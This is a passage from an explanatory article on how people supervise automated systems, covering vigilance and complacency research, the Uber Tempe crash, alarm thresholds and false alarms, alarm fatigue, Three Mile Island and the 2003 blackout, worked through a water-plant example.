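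Detection can fall much further for extremely rare targets. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players look for forbidden items in X-rayed bags. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. A supervisor who checks the chlorine reading once an hour would see a dosing fault in at most about one check in 1,000, within the range where players missed most items. A chlorine reading is much easier to check than a crowded suitcase, so the supervisor should do better than 27%, but only testing would show how much better.

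### Reliable automation and the checks people skip

In the experiments described so far, people searched for the target themselves. A supervisor usually has automation that does most of the searching, which gives them a reason to look elsewhere. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave 24 volunteers a simulated flight in which they steered and managed the fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges. The automation normally corrected a gauge that went wrong, but if it failed to, the volunteer had to notice and step in.

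For half of the volunteers, the automation corrected the same share of malfunctions throughout, either 56% or 88%. For the other half, the share switched between these two levels every 10 minutes. Volunteers detected about 33% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant, compared with about 82% when it varied. The difference appeared after roughly 20 minutes.

In a second experiment, other volunteers had only the gauges to watch, and those with constant automation monitored them well. Tiredness or boredom would have affected people with a single task at least as much, so the poor performance in the first experiment seems to have come from how people divided their attention. They had other work to do and had learned what to expect of the automation.

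The experimenters called this complacency, but Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and Complacency*, objected that the experiment could not show that the volunteers were complacent. A person with three tasks cannot watch one gauge continuously. Even someone who divides their time optimally will check a reliable instrument only now and then, and will sometimes miss a failure between checks. The volunteers may have been complacent, or they may have checked sensibly and been unlucky. To tell which, the experimenters would have had to work out how often a person doing all three tasks well should check the gauge.

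At the water plant, suppose the alarm fails to sound in one dosing fault out of 10, so a silent fault occurs once in 10,000 hours. If the supervisor looks at the reading every 10 minutes, they will see a silent fault within 10 minutes of when the alarm should have sounded, leaving at least 6 minutes to decide and close the valve. Even if this always works, they will make 60,000 checks for each silent fault they catch. Preventing unsafe water saves 1,000 units, so each check is worth a sixtieth of a unit, or one three-thousandth of the cost of a needless stop. If looking up from other work costs more than that, the supervisor is right to check less often, even though some silent faults will then get through.

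If the alarm instead missed half of all faults, a silent fault would occur every 2,000 hours and each check would be five times as valuable. A supervisor who still checked only as often as a good alarm requires would then be complacent.

A person can miss a failure without being complacent. To prove complacency, researchers therefore need a record of what the supervisor checked, taken from eye movements or the screens they opened, and a standard, set beforehand, for what they should have checked. *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) came close to meeting these requirements. An automated aid diagnosed faults in a simulated process plant, and the experimenters knew which readings a person had to consult to verify each diagnosis. They counted how many of these readings the 24 participants opened before accepting the advice. Participants generally opened too few,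 including some who never accepted a wrong diagnosis. This shows that a person can be complacent without making an error.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

The NTSB had much of this evidence when it investigated the Uber crash in Tempe. A camera inside the car had recorded the safety driver, and the car's computers had logged what the automation detected. In its 2019 report, the NTSB reconstructed how the car hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road outside a crosswalk.

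| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The driver looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle; the car is travelling at 71 km/h |
| 5.2 | The laser sensor detects her, and the software changes the classification to an unknown object that is not moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The software switches repeatedly between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
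| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | The software again treats her as an unknown object, now partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The software recognises that a collision is imminent and begins a one-second delay |
| About 1 | The driver looks up |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, a warning sounds and the car starts to slow down |
| 0.02 | The driver takes hold of the steering wheel, which switches the automation off |
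| 0.7 after impact | The driver brakes |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber had added the one-second delay because the system often detected emergencies that did not exist, and the company did not want the car to brake hard for them. It had also disabled the car maker's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. The design therefore relied on the driver to act, but gave her no warning until a fifth of a second before the impact.

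If the car could slow by 7 metres per second every second, the driver had to be braking at least 1.4 seconds before the impact to stop in time, but she looked up later than that. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least to hit her at a lower speed.

The NTSB called the driver's distraction a typical effect of complacency, and the charge holds here despite Moray and Inagaki's objection. According to the Tempe police, she had spent nearly 7 of the last 22 minutes looking down. The car travelled almost 100 metres during her final glance. Uber employed her because the prototype might fail, so no reasonable estimate of the risk would justify looking away from the road for so long.

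The NTSB also found that Uber had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one some months before the crash. Uber had video of its drivers but seldom reviewed it, so a driver could spend a third of a trip looking down without the company finding out.

### Drivers who saw the obstacle and did not brake

Experiments at Volvo showed that making drivers watch the road, the obvious lesson from Tempe, is not enough. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised a car that steered and kept its distance almost perfectly for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle in front swerved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a large rubbish bag, and the automation did not respond.

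Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the experimenters had told them that the system had limits and that the driver was responsible. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

These drivers had perceived the obstacle but apparently expected the car to deal with it. In terms of situation awareness, they failed at projection. Half an hour of faultless driving had shaped their expectations more than the instructions had. Drivers on a test track may also assume that someone will keep them safe, so the figure could be lower on a public road. On the other hand, owners who have used such a system for months have had far longer to learn to trust it.

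### What eye movements can reveal

Cameras can now track a supervisor's gaze continuously, and researchers hope to use this to detect failing attention before it delays a response. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (2026), Ficarella, Maille and colleagues had 12 people watch a simplified cockpit display for about 90 minutes. The participants had to judge whether each change the autopilot made followed a rule, and they waited between 8 and 92 seconds for the next change.

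People responded more slowly after longer waits, but the slowdown from the shortest wait to the longest was only about a quarter of a second, and their judgements stayed about 90% accurate. The experimenters removed the trials in which people gave no answer, roughly a tenth of the total, so these results leave out complete misses, which matter most when responses are late.

The experiment distinguished mind wandering from sleepiness, which a supervisor's manager might confuse. After a long wait, people's eyes moved less and rested longer on each spot, so their minds may have been wandering. As the session went on, they blinked more often and for longer, which suggests sleepiness. A supervisor whose mind wanders between events may need something to do, while a sleepy one needs rest.

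However, the method is still weak as a warning device. A program used eye movements in the seconds before a change to predict whether the person would respond slowly or quickly, but it was right at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If a plant used these predictions to alert its supervisors, it would send almost as many unnecessary alerts as useful ones. Ficarella and colleagues also point out that their task was far simpler than work in a real cockpit, and that they still need to test pilots in flight simulators.

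### Shorter watches

Mackworth's experiment gives good evidence for breaks, and later research supports it, but breaks take a lot of staff time. If each person alternates half an hour of watching with half an hour of other work, the watch needs two people instead of one.

Mackworth's figures give a rough upper limit on the benefit of shorter watches at the water plant. His observers missed about 24% of signals over two hours but 16% in the first half-hour. With nine faults a year and no alarm, shorter watches would prevent about three unsafe-water incidents every four years, saving some 750 units a year. If the plant has an alarm that catches nine faults out of 10, the saving falls to about 75 units a year, equivalent to avoiding one and a half needless stops. That would hardly justify a second supervisor. Breaks make more sense where people have to find brief signals with no alarm, as the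 wartime radar operators did.

Managers should schedule breaks by the clock instead of waiting for people to say they need one. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025), Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues kept 36 military personnel awake for more than 24 hours while they searched sonar images for threats, with software that highlighted likely targets. They kept detecting threats equally well, but their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. They searched without the software only while they were still alert, so the experiment cannot show that the software protected them from the effects of fatigue.

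### Seeded faults

Airports in many countries already show baggage screeners fake threats during real work. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that software projects a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, and tells screeners immediately if they have spotted a fake. Authorities use this mainly to train screeners and measure their performance, but it may also help screeners notice real threats by making threats seem less rare.

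Becker and colleagues tested the idea with 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. In the ordinary condition, 25 of 250 displays contained a T. In the other condition, the experimenters added 50 displays with feedback, either in a single batch, half of which contained a T, or scattered through the session, all with a T. Both methods helped the students find more of the real Ts, with hardly any false alarms. The students also searched for longer before deciding there was no T, 2.99 seconds on average instead of 2.76.

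When students looked for both Ts and Os, however, the added displays helped mainly with whichever letter appeared in them more often. Eye tracking suggested that the added targets drew the students' gaze towards similar shapes without making them inspect more of the display. A water plant that seeds only sudden pump failures may therefore do little to help its supervisors notice a slow leak.

Other results are less encouraging. Wolfe's group had earlier tried seven ways to help people miss fewer rare targets, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, those bursts also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases did no better than having two people read each image.

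The software has to reveal that a fault is artificial after the supervisor responds but before the valve moves. One artificial fault in every eight-hour shift would give the water plant 1,095 a year, compared with nine real ones. If supervisors closed the valve each time, the needless stops would do almost 55,000 units of harm, six times as much as letting all nine real faults through. Supervisors will also learn that more than 99% of low readings are artificial, and may respond to a real one without urgency. Adding only one artificial fault a week would reduce this danger, but it would also do less to make faults feel common, and no experiment described here establishes the best rate.

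### Periodic manual work

In the simulated flights, people monitored the automation better after briefly doing its job themselves. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, used much the same simulation, with three 30-minute sessions. Halfway through, some participants took over the engine gauges for 10 minutes. Until then, all participants had detected few of the automation's failures. Afterwards, those who had taken a turn detected significantly more than those who had not.

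Unlike breaks or warnings, manual work also preserves the practical skills that Bainbridge expected automation to erode. But the evidence for manual periods comes from a laboratory experiment that followed people for less than an hour afterward, so it does not show how often a supervisor would need one. Handing real work to a person who is out of practice is also risky. The water plant could reduce this risk by scheduling manual periods when demand is low and letting the automation block any dose outside safe limits.

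### Gaze monitoring with warnings

A camera that warns a driver who looks away is cheap, runs all the time and addresses the behaviour that led to Herzberg's death. If Uber's car had sounded a warning after the driver had looked down for 2 seconds, she would have heard it about 4 seconds before the impact and had about 2.6 seconds to start braking. That is close to the average takeover time in the simulator studies, so an average driver might just have stopped in time, but a slow one would not have. The device would also have sounded many times earlier in the trip, and those warnings might have changed her behaviour or alerted her employer.

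Gaze is much less useful as evidence of how well someone is searching. Becker and colleagues report that showing people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at did not make their searches more thorough or reduce misses of rare targets. A camera would not have warned the 21 Volvo drivers, because they were already looking at the obstacle when they hit it.

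## Setting alarms that people neither ignore nor obey blindly

With an alarm, a supervisor does not have to spot faults unaided, but the alarm helps only if they take it seriously. When faults are rare, most alerts from even a good alarm are false, and people who have heard many false alarms may stop responding.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the water plant has 100 dosing faults in 100,000 hours, and its alarm sounds in 95% of faults and in 1% of normal hours. The alarm then sounds for 95 of the faults and in 999 of the 99,900 normal hours. The supervisor hears 1,094 alarms, of which 95, or about 8.7%, are true. Statisticians call this share the alarm's positive predictive value.

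The alarm is still very informative, since a fault is 87 times as likely in an hour when it sounds as in an average hour. But faults are so rare that the chance of one is still less than 1 in 10. If faults occurred in one hour out of 100, about half of the same device's alarms would be true. So a plant that halves its faults through better maintenance also roughly halves the share of its alarms that are true.

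The designer can change the threshold, which here is how far the chlorine reading must fall before the alarm sounds. The table shows what happens if the readings in normal and faulty hours follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The costs are for a supervisor who closes the valve at every alarm without checking and never notices a fault that the alarm misses.

| Faults caught | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are true | Cost a year, in units |
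|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 438 | 2% | 22,000 |
| 95% | 88 | 9% | 4,800 |
| 81% | 9 | 45% | 2,100 |
| 60% | 1 | 86% | 3,600 |

A designer who worries only about missed faults will choose the 99% setting. Compared with the 95% setting, it catches about one more fault every three years but raises 350 more false alarms every year. A supervisor who obeyed every alarm at the 99% setting would do more harm than one who had no alarm at all, in which case the plant's nine faults a year would cost about 8,800 units. Designers are still tempted to set thresholds this low because a missed fault may lead to an inquiry, while each false alarm causes the supervisor only a little trouble.

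The 81% setting is the cheapest in the table, but the table doesn't account for warning time. When a fault develops gradually, the reading takes longer to fall to a lower alarm level. If the alarm sounded 14 minutes after the fault began instead of 10, the time margin would shrink from 16 minutes to 12.

### Reacting to an alarm and trusting its silence

People can respond to an alarm system in two ways, which the engineer Joachim Meyer named compliance and reliance. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define compliance as the tendency to act when an alert calls for action, and reliance as the tendency not to act when there is no alert.

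Ideally, a supervisor's compliance would depend only on how often alarms are true, and their reliance only on how often silence means that all is well. At the 95% setting, 10 out of 11 alarms in the water plant are false, but only about one silent hour in 20,000 contains a fault. A sensible supervisor would therefore doubt an alarm but assume that all is well when there isn't one.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether compliance and reliance are independent. They had 32 students steer with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The students had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 normal trials. The fourth group's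 alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both imperfect alarms were right in 60% of trials, and the students knew which kind of error to expect.

False alarms reduced compliance. Students with the false-alarm-prone system took an average of 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with the perfect system, apparently because they checked the gauge first. They were also worse at telling failures from normal trials than students who had no alarm. Misses did not reduce compliance, and students with the miss-prone system responded to its rare alarms in 0.37 seconds.

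Both misses and false alarms damaged reliance. Students whose alarm often missed failures kept checking the gauge, and their steering suffered. False alarms also harmed steering while the alarm was silent, even though silence always meant that nothing had failed. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that they may make people distrust the whole system.

Eye movements give some support for this account of compliance. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) found that an alarm prone to misses drew people's eyes away from the ground they were searching, while one prone to false alarms made them slower to look at the system that had set it off.

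The experiment with the gauge had only eight students in each group, and other evidence favours allowing some false alarms. In Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), student pilots complied less as a traffic alert became more prone to false alarms, but they performed better on their flying task. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that four false alarms for every miss could be justified. The water plant has about 200 false alarms for every miss at the 95% setting and about five at the 81% setting.

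### When an alarm is worse than none

Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon estimated in 2007 how reliable an automated aid must be to help the person using it. According to *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), Wickens and Dixon took 35 comparisons from 16 studies, scored each by whether people did significantly better or worse with the aid than without it, and fitted a line to the scores. The line crossed from harm to benefit where the aid was right in 70% of cases, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

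Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration, using the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. They put the crossing point at 65%, but with a much wider interval of 39% to 72%. Only two of their 12 studies had results in which the aid made performance worse. Both came from Dixon and Wickens's research group, and one was the experiment with the gauge. Without them, Rein and colleagues could not have estimated a crossing point. In a later experiment, *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, aids that were right 85% or 96% of the time improved people's performance, while one that was right 60% of the time did not. This supports the idea that weak aids help little, but not that they do harm.

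A designer should not apply the 70% figure to alarms for rare faults. The water plant's alarm is right in 99% of hours because it is correctly silent in nearly all of them, yet 10 out of 11 times it sounds, there is no fault. A disconnected alarm would be right in 99.9% of hours. Rein and colleagues met the same problem with software that warns air traffic controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft. The software scored above their 65% mark if they counted all its correct silences, and below it if they counted none.

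The share of alarms that are true seems a better measure, but Rein and colleagues found no reliable link between that share and performance across the studies. There is therefore no general cut-off for how often an alarm must be true. The designer has to consider the consequences of a false alarm and how easily the supervisor can check it.

### The cry-wolf effect in air traffic control

The "cry-wolf effect" is the tendency to respond slowly, or not at all, to true alarms after many false ones. Air traffic controllers seem likely to be prone to it because they receive many nuisance alerts. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisances at US centres handling aircraft en route.

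Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined records of 495 real conflict alerts to see whether false alerts made controllers less responsive. They found that 45% of the alerts were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across centres. Controllers left more alerts unanswered at centres with more false alerts, but there was no evidence that they were ignoring true ones or responding more slowly. Often they had already changed an aircraft's course before the alert. The conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), adds that centres with more false alerts did not have more cases of aircraft coming too close together.

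These results come from real work, so they are better evidence about air traffic control than a laboratory task with students. But they do not rule out the effect elsewhere. Controllers watch the aircraft on radar and may see a conflict developing before the alert, so they can judge the alert quickly, whereas the students had to do mental arithmetic with a poor gauge. The controllers' alerts were also true more than half of the time, compared with one in 11 at the water plant.

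A much worse alert system could still produce the effect. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 conflict alerts from a system in West African airspace over 11 months, and experts judged 313 of them false. A controller who ignored every alert would have been wrong only twice, so controllers could easily learn to ignore them, and the habit would be hard to notice.

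### Alarm floods

Even true alarms can be useless if too many sound at once. On 24 July 1994, lightning disrupted the process at an oil refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, the control room received an alarm every two or three seconds for several hours. The staff did not notice liquid building up in a vessel, which overfilled, and an explosion followed. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two people had to deal with 275 alarms. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, by Britain's safety regulator, HSE, also lists control panel graphics that gave no overview of the process as a cause.

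Engineers commonly define an alarm flood as more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes for one person. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) gives limits drawn mainly from the American standard ISA-18.2 and the industry guide EEMUA 191.

| Measure for one supervisor | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in 10 minutes | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Most alarms in any 10 minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
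| Share of time in a flood | under 1% | over 2.5% |
| Alarms that stay active for a long time, such as 24 hours | fewer than 5 | more than 20 |

The average of one alarm in 10 minutes is based on the assumption that a person needs about that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the process recover. People can perhaps handle 10 in 10 minutes for a short while if the alarms are simple, according to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering. At Milford Haven, each person received about 125 in 10 minutes. The limits suit large plants with a central control room, and the IChemE Safety Centre advises smaller plants to adjust them. These figures predate the fourth edition of EEMUA's guide, *Alarm Systems* (2024).

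A plant can meet the average limit and still have mostly false alarms. With 500 devices like the one on the chlorine doser, each sounding falsely in 1% of hours, a supervisor would hear about five false alarms an hour, slightly under the limit of one every 10 minutes, or six an hour. The designer therefore needs to measure how often alarms are true as well as how often they sound.

Alarm floods often happen because a single failure disturbs many measurements. If the water plant loses power, alarms for low flow, low pressure and low chlorine may follow within a minute. *Alarm Management* (2022), a bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health, describes software that temporarily hides alarms that staff would expect after a shutdown and displays only the most relevant. This helps the supervisor find the cause, but it could also hide a second fault. If a pipe burst during the power failure,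 the software might hide the low-pressure alarm as an expected result of the outage.

### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Hospital staff may become so tired of alarms that they stop reacting to them, known as alarm fatigue. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, counted 396,011 alarms from patient monitors at three Swedish emergency departments in two months. At the two busier hospitals, this came to 17 or 18 alarms an hour for each nurse, or about three every 10 minutes, a rate that would count as poor in a process plant. About 85% were technical alarms, meaning the monitor could not get a reading, perhaps because an electrode had come loose.

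Staff confirmed the most severe alarms after a median of 11 seconds and less severe clinical alarms after 132 seconds. When there were 100 more alarms an hour, they took about 21 seconds longer to confirm the less severe ones but less than a second longer to confirm the most severe. Staff therefore seem to keep responding quickly to the most severe alarms even when overloaded. But staff can confirm an alarm without helping the patient, and Johansson and colleagues could not tell which alarms were true.

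Most of the evidence on reducing alarms in intensive care comes from studies that did not assign staff or wards at random. In one such study, included in the 2026 review *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, adjusting the alarm limits for heart and breathing rates by 15% led to 43% fewer alarms that required no action, without compromising patient safety.

A randomised trial tested a different kind of hospital alarm, which sounds when a patient at risk of falling gets out of a bed or chair. Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, had 18 wards in Melbourne either reduce their use of these alarms or stop using them. Before the trial, managers and clinicians had agreed to accept up to 2 more falls per 1,000 bed-days, or about 300 more over the trial's 157,000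 bed-days.

The estimated increase was 0.22 falls per 1,000 bed-days on wards that reduced their alarms, and the upper limit of the confidence interval only just met the agreed margin. The estimated increase was 0.90 on wards told to stop using them, but the upper limit was 3.68, so the trial could not show that stopping was safe. Patients on those wards reported that alarms disturbed their sleep less. Many wards did not fully follow their instructions, which makes both results harder to interpret. The results tentatively support using fewer of these alarms, but they are not evidence about switching off heart monitors.

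### Choosing how to improve an alarm

Removing alarms that call for no action is usually the best first step, because it reduces noise without missing any fault the supervisor could have acted on. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* states that every alarm should have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out. At the water plant, a message that the doser has finished a routine cleaning cycle belongs in a log. A loose electrode in a hospital does need attention, but the alert could go quietly to the nearest nurse instead of sounding across the department.

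Alarms can also chatter, switching on and off repeatedly as a reading hovers around the threshold. Engineers can prevent this by adding a short delay or by keeping the alarm on until the reading has clearly recovered. A delay uses up part of the time margin, so a 2-minute delay at the water plant would leave 14 minutes.

Combining sensors reduces false alarms much more. Suppose the plant adds a second chlorine sensor as good as the first, and the alarm sounds only when both readings are low. If the sensors' errors are independent, the alarm catches 90% of faults and sounds falsely in one of every 10,000 normal hours, so about 90% of alarms are true. No single-sensor threshold in the earlier table does as well.

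The benefit of requiring both readings to be low depends heavily on the sensors' errors being independent. If a tenth of each sensor's false readings come from something that affects both, such as a blocked sampling pipe, only about 46% of alarms are true. The designer should therefore use a different type of sensor or a separate pipe where possible. Sounding the alarm when either reading is low would catch nearly all faults, but fewer than 5% of alarms would be true.

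With two sensors, the plant can also grade its alarms by likelihood. It could sound a loud alarm when both readings are low and show a quiet notice when only one is. The supervisor would see about 170 notices a year. Only one in 200 would be true, so the supervisor could reasonably finish a phone call before looking at one. But about one fault in 10 would produce only a notice. In the Swedish hospitals, a quarter of the less severe alarms went unconfirmed for almost 15 minutes or longer. A similar delay at the water plant would use up nearly the whole time margin.

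Experiments on graded alarms have had mixed results. In 1988, Robert Sorkin and colleagues found that alarms showing how likely a problem was could help people divide their attention between two tasks. But Wickens and Colcombe found no benefit from using three alert levels instead of two. A designer should probably use few levels, and only if the supervisor would respond differently to each.

Supervisors can judge an alarm more quickly when the evidence is shown beside it. The plant's screen could display both chlorine readings over the past hour, along with how often similar alarms have been true. Students in the gauge experiment agreed with only 35% of the false alarms because they could check the gauge, but checking slowed them down. Evidence that is quick to read should shorten this delay. It cannot help a supervisor who never looks at it, and it does not reduce the number of interruptions.

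Raising the threshold is easy and may be right when false alarms are very common, but it always means missing some true alarms or getting them later. It therefore makes sense to remove useless alarms and look for better evidence first. Designers face the same choices with prompts for a person to approve an AI agent's actions.

### How the failures show in the logs

A log can reveal several problems, but it needs to record when each alarm sounded, what the supervisor looked at and did, and whether the alarm was true.

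| Problem | Pattern in the log |
|---|---|
| Supervisors ignore alarms | They take longer and longer to act, even on true alarms |
| Supervisors obey alarms blindly | They close the valve within seconds at true and false alarms alike, without opening the readings |
| Supervisors trust silence too much | Faults that the alarm missed continue for a long time, and nobody had opened the readings |
| Supervisors trust silence too little | They open the readings constantly in quiet hours, while other work falls behind |
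| The threshold is too low | Most alarms are false, and many clear without any action |
| The threshold is too high | Laboratory samples or customer complaints reveal faults that set off no alarm |
| Alarms come in floods | More than 10 sound in 10 minutes, and supervisors acknowledge them in batches |
| Supervisors work around the alarm system | They keep switching alarms off temporarily, or leave them active for days |

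Response times alone can mislead. A supervisor who presses the acknowledge button at once may only want to stop the noise. An unanswered alarm may also be a good sign, as it was when air traffic controllers had already dealt with the conflict.

Rare faults make slow responses hard to detect. At the 95% setting, the water plant has about eight true alarms a year, spread over several supervisors, so it could take years to show that one supervisor has begun to respond late. Seeded faults would provide more cases to measure.

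## Showing the supervisor what the system is doing

After an alarm brings the supervisor to the panel, they have to work out what is wrong. How long that takes depends largely on the display. A good display lets the supervisor answer five questions at any moment.

| Question | A possible answer at the water plant |
|---|---|
| What is the system doing? | The doser is adding chlorine at its usual rate |
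| On what evidence? | Two sensors agree, and both sent a reading 20 seconds ago |
| What will it do next? | It will raise the dose in 5 minutes, because demand is rising |
| How close is it to its limits? | The pump is working at 70% of its capacity |
| Is the display itself working? | A test signal passed through the alarm system 30 seconds ago |

Designers can easily forget to show how close a system is to its limits, because automation that is compensating for a fault keeps the main reading normal. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can camouflage a failure this way until it is too late to correct. Suppose the plant's pump normally runs at 40% of its capacity but is wearing out, so the doser has to drive it 5 percentage points harder every hour to deliver the same dose. The chlorine reading stays on target for 12 hours, then starts to fall when the pump reaches 100%. A supervisor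 who sees only the chlorine reading gets no warning during those 12 hours, but one who can also see how hard the pump is working could call a mechanic before the reading falls.

### The valve light at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a valve on top of the pressuriser stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The pressuriser is a tank that regulates the pressure of the reactor's cooling water. The valve opened correctly when the pressure rose but did not close when the pressure fell, so cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

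The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the valve's light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators took the light to mean that the valve was shut, and did not heed other signs of a leak.

They also saw the water level in the pressuriser rising. A high level there normally means that the reactor has plenty of water, but when the leak is at the top of the pressuriser, the level can rise while the reactor loses water. Their training had conditioned them to keep the level within limits, and they feared that the pressuriser would fill completely, leaving no cushion of steam to absorb changes in pressure. So when emergency pumps started automatically, they cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core went without water for long periods and was severely damaged. The Commission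 concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not reduced the flow.

Reducing the flow would have made sense if the valve had been shut and the reactor full. The operators' account of what was happening was coherent but wrong, and they kept the flow low for long periods when they could have looked for a leak.

An accurate light would have helped, but it might not have been enough. More than 100 alarms sounded early in the accident, some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and several instruments went off their scales. The printer that recorded the alarms ran more than an hour behind and at one point jammed. The operators' training and written procedures were also poor. In September 1977, operators at another plant, Davis-Besse in Ohio, had reduced emergency cooling in a similar situation, apparently because they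 too relied on the rising water level. That reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and someone closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes, so the mistake had no serious consequences. The manufacturer and the regulator investigated but did not tell other plants what operators should do.

The design rule from Three Mile Island is to display the measured state of the equipment, not the command sent to it. Displaying both and highlighting any disagreement is better still. Records of what AI agents do should likewise distinguish attempted actions from completed ones.

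At the water plant, a light that comes on when the supervisor presses "close" would be useless if the valve had stuck. A switch on the valve that detects its position would be better, and a flow meter beyond the valve would be better still, because the supervisor needs to know whether water is still moving. Suppose the supervisor presses the button 6 minutes after the alarm, with 10 minutes of the time margin left. If the meter shows within a couple of minutes that water is still flowing, they can probably close another valve by hand in time. Without the meter, they may think the problem is solved until customers complain. The meter can fail too, but if it shows flow through a closed valve, the supervisor only makes an unnecessary walk to the second valve.

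### The silent alarm in Ohio

In the power cut of 14 August 2003, the controllers' alarm software stopped working without their knowledge. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*, 50 million people lost electricity. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* traces the start of the power cut to northern Ohio, where FirstEnergy ran the grid. A regional coordinator, MISO, was supposed to watch for wider dangers.

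| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's software for estimating the state of the grid produces an unusable result |
| About 13:07 | An analyst has fixed the problem but forgets to switch the software's automatic runs back on, and goes to lunch |
| 13:31 | A large generating unit near Cleveland shuts down |
| Shortly after 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software fails |
| About 14:40 | MISO discovers that its own software is not running automatically |
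| 15:05 | FirstEnergy loses the first of several major lines to contact with trees, and its controllers do not know |
| About 15:46 | FirstEnergy, MISO and their neighbours have begun to realise that the grid is in danger |
| 16:04 | MISO's software is fully working again |
| 16:06 | The loss of another major line starts an uncontrollable cascade of failures |

*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by the grid reliability organisation NERC, found that more than 90 minutes passed before FirstEnergy's controllers began to suspect a fault in their alarm software. They had received no new alarms since 14:14 and assumed that nothing was wrong, which is sensible only while the alarm software works.

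Besides the failed alarm, the Task Force blamed FirstEnergy for not routinely calculating whether its grid could survive the loss of another line and for not preparing its controllers well for emergencies. By 15:46, cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have been the only way left to prevent the blackout. Nobody tried this, and it may already have been too late. A working alarm would have given the controllers about 40 more minutes to respond after the first line failed, but they would still have had to understand the danger and act on it.

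The blackout's lesson for designers is that a supervisor must be able to tell whether an alarm is silent because nothing is wrong or because it has failed. Engineers make this possible with a "heartbeat", a test signal that the system sends at regular intervals, and a separate device that sounds if the signal stops. The signal has to pass through every part of the alarm system. On the afternoon of the blackout, FirstEnergy's computer staff restarted a failed server but did not check with the controllers, who were still not receiving alarms.

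If the water plant's alarm software freezes and nobody notices for a week, there is about a 15% chance, at the plant's base rate, that a dosing fault will occur without triggering an alarm. A heartbeat signal from the software every minute would almost eliminate the risk of missing a fault this way. The display should also show when each reading last changed or arrived, and grey out old readings, because a frozen number looks the same as a steady one.

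### How automation erodes understanding

Even with an accurate display, people can lose track of a system if the automation makes most of the decisions. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in 1995 with a navigation task and an expert system, software that recommends decisions using rules drawn from specialists. Some participants made every decision themselves. For others, the software gave advice, acted only with their approval, acted unless they vetoed its choice, or made every decision. Then the expert system failed, and all the participants had to decide for themselves.

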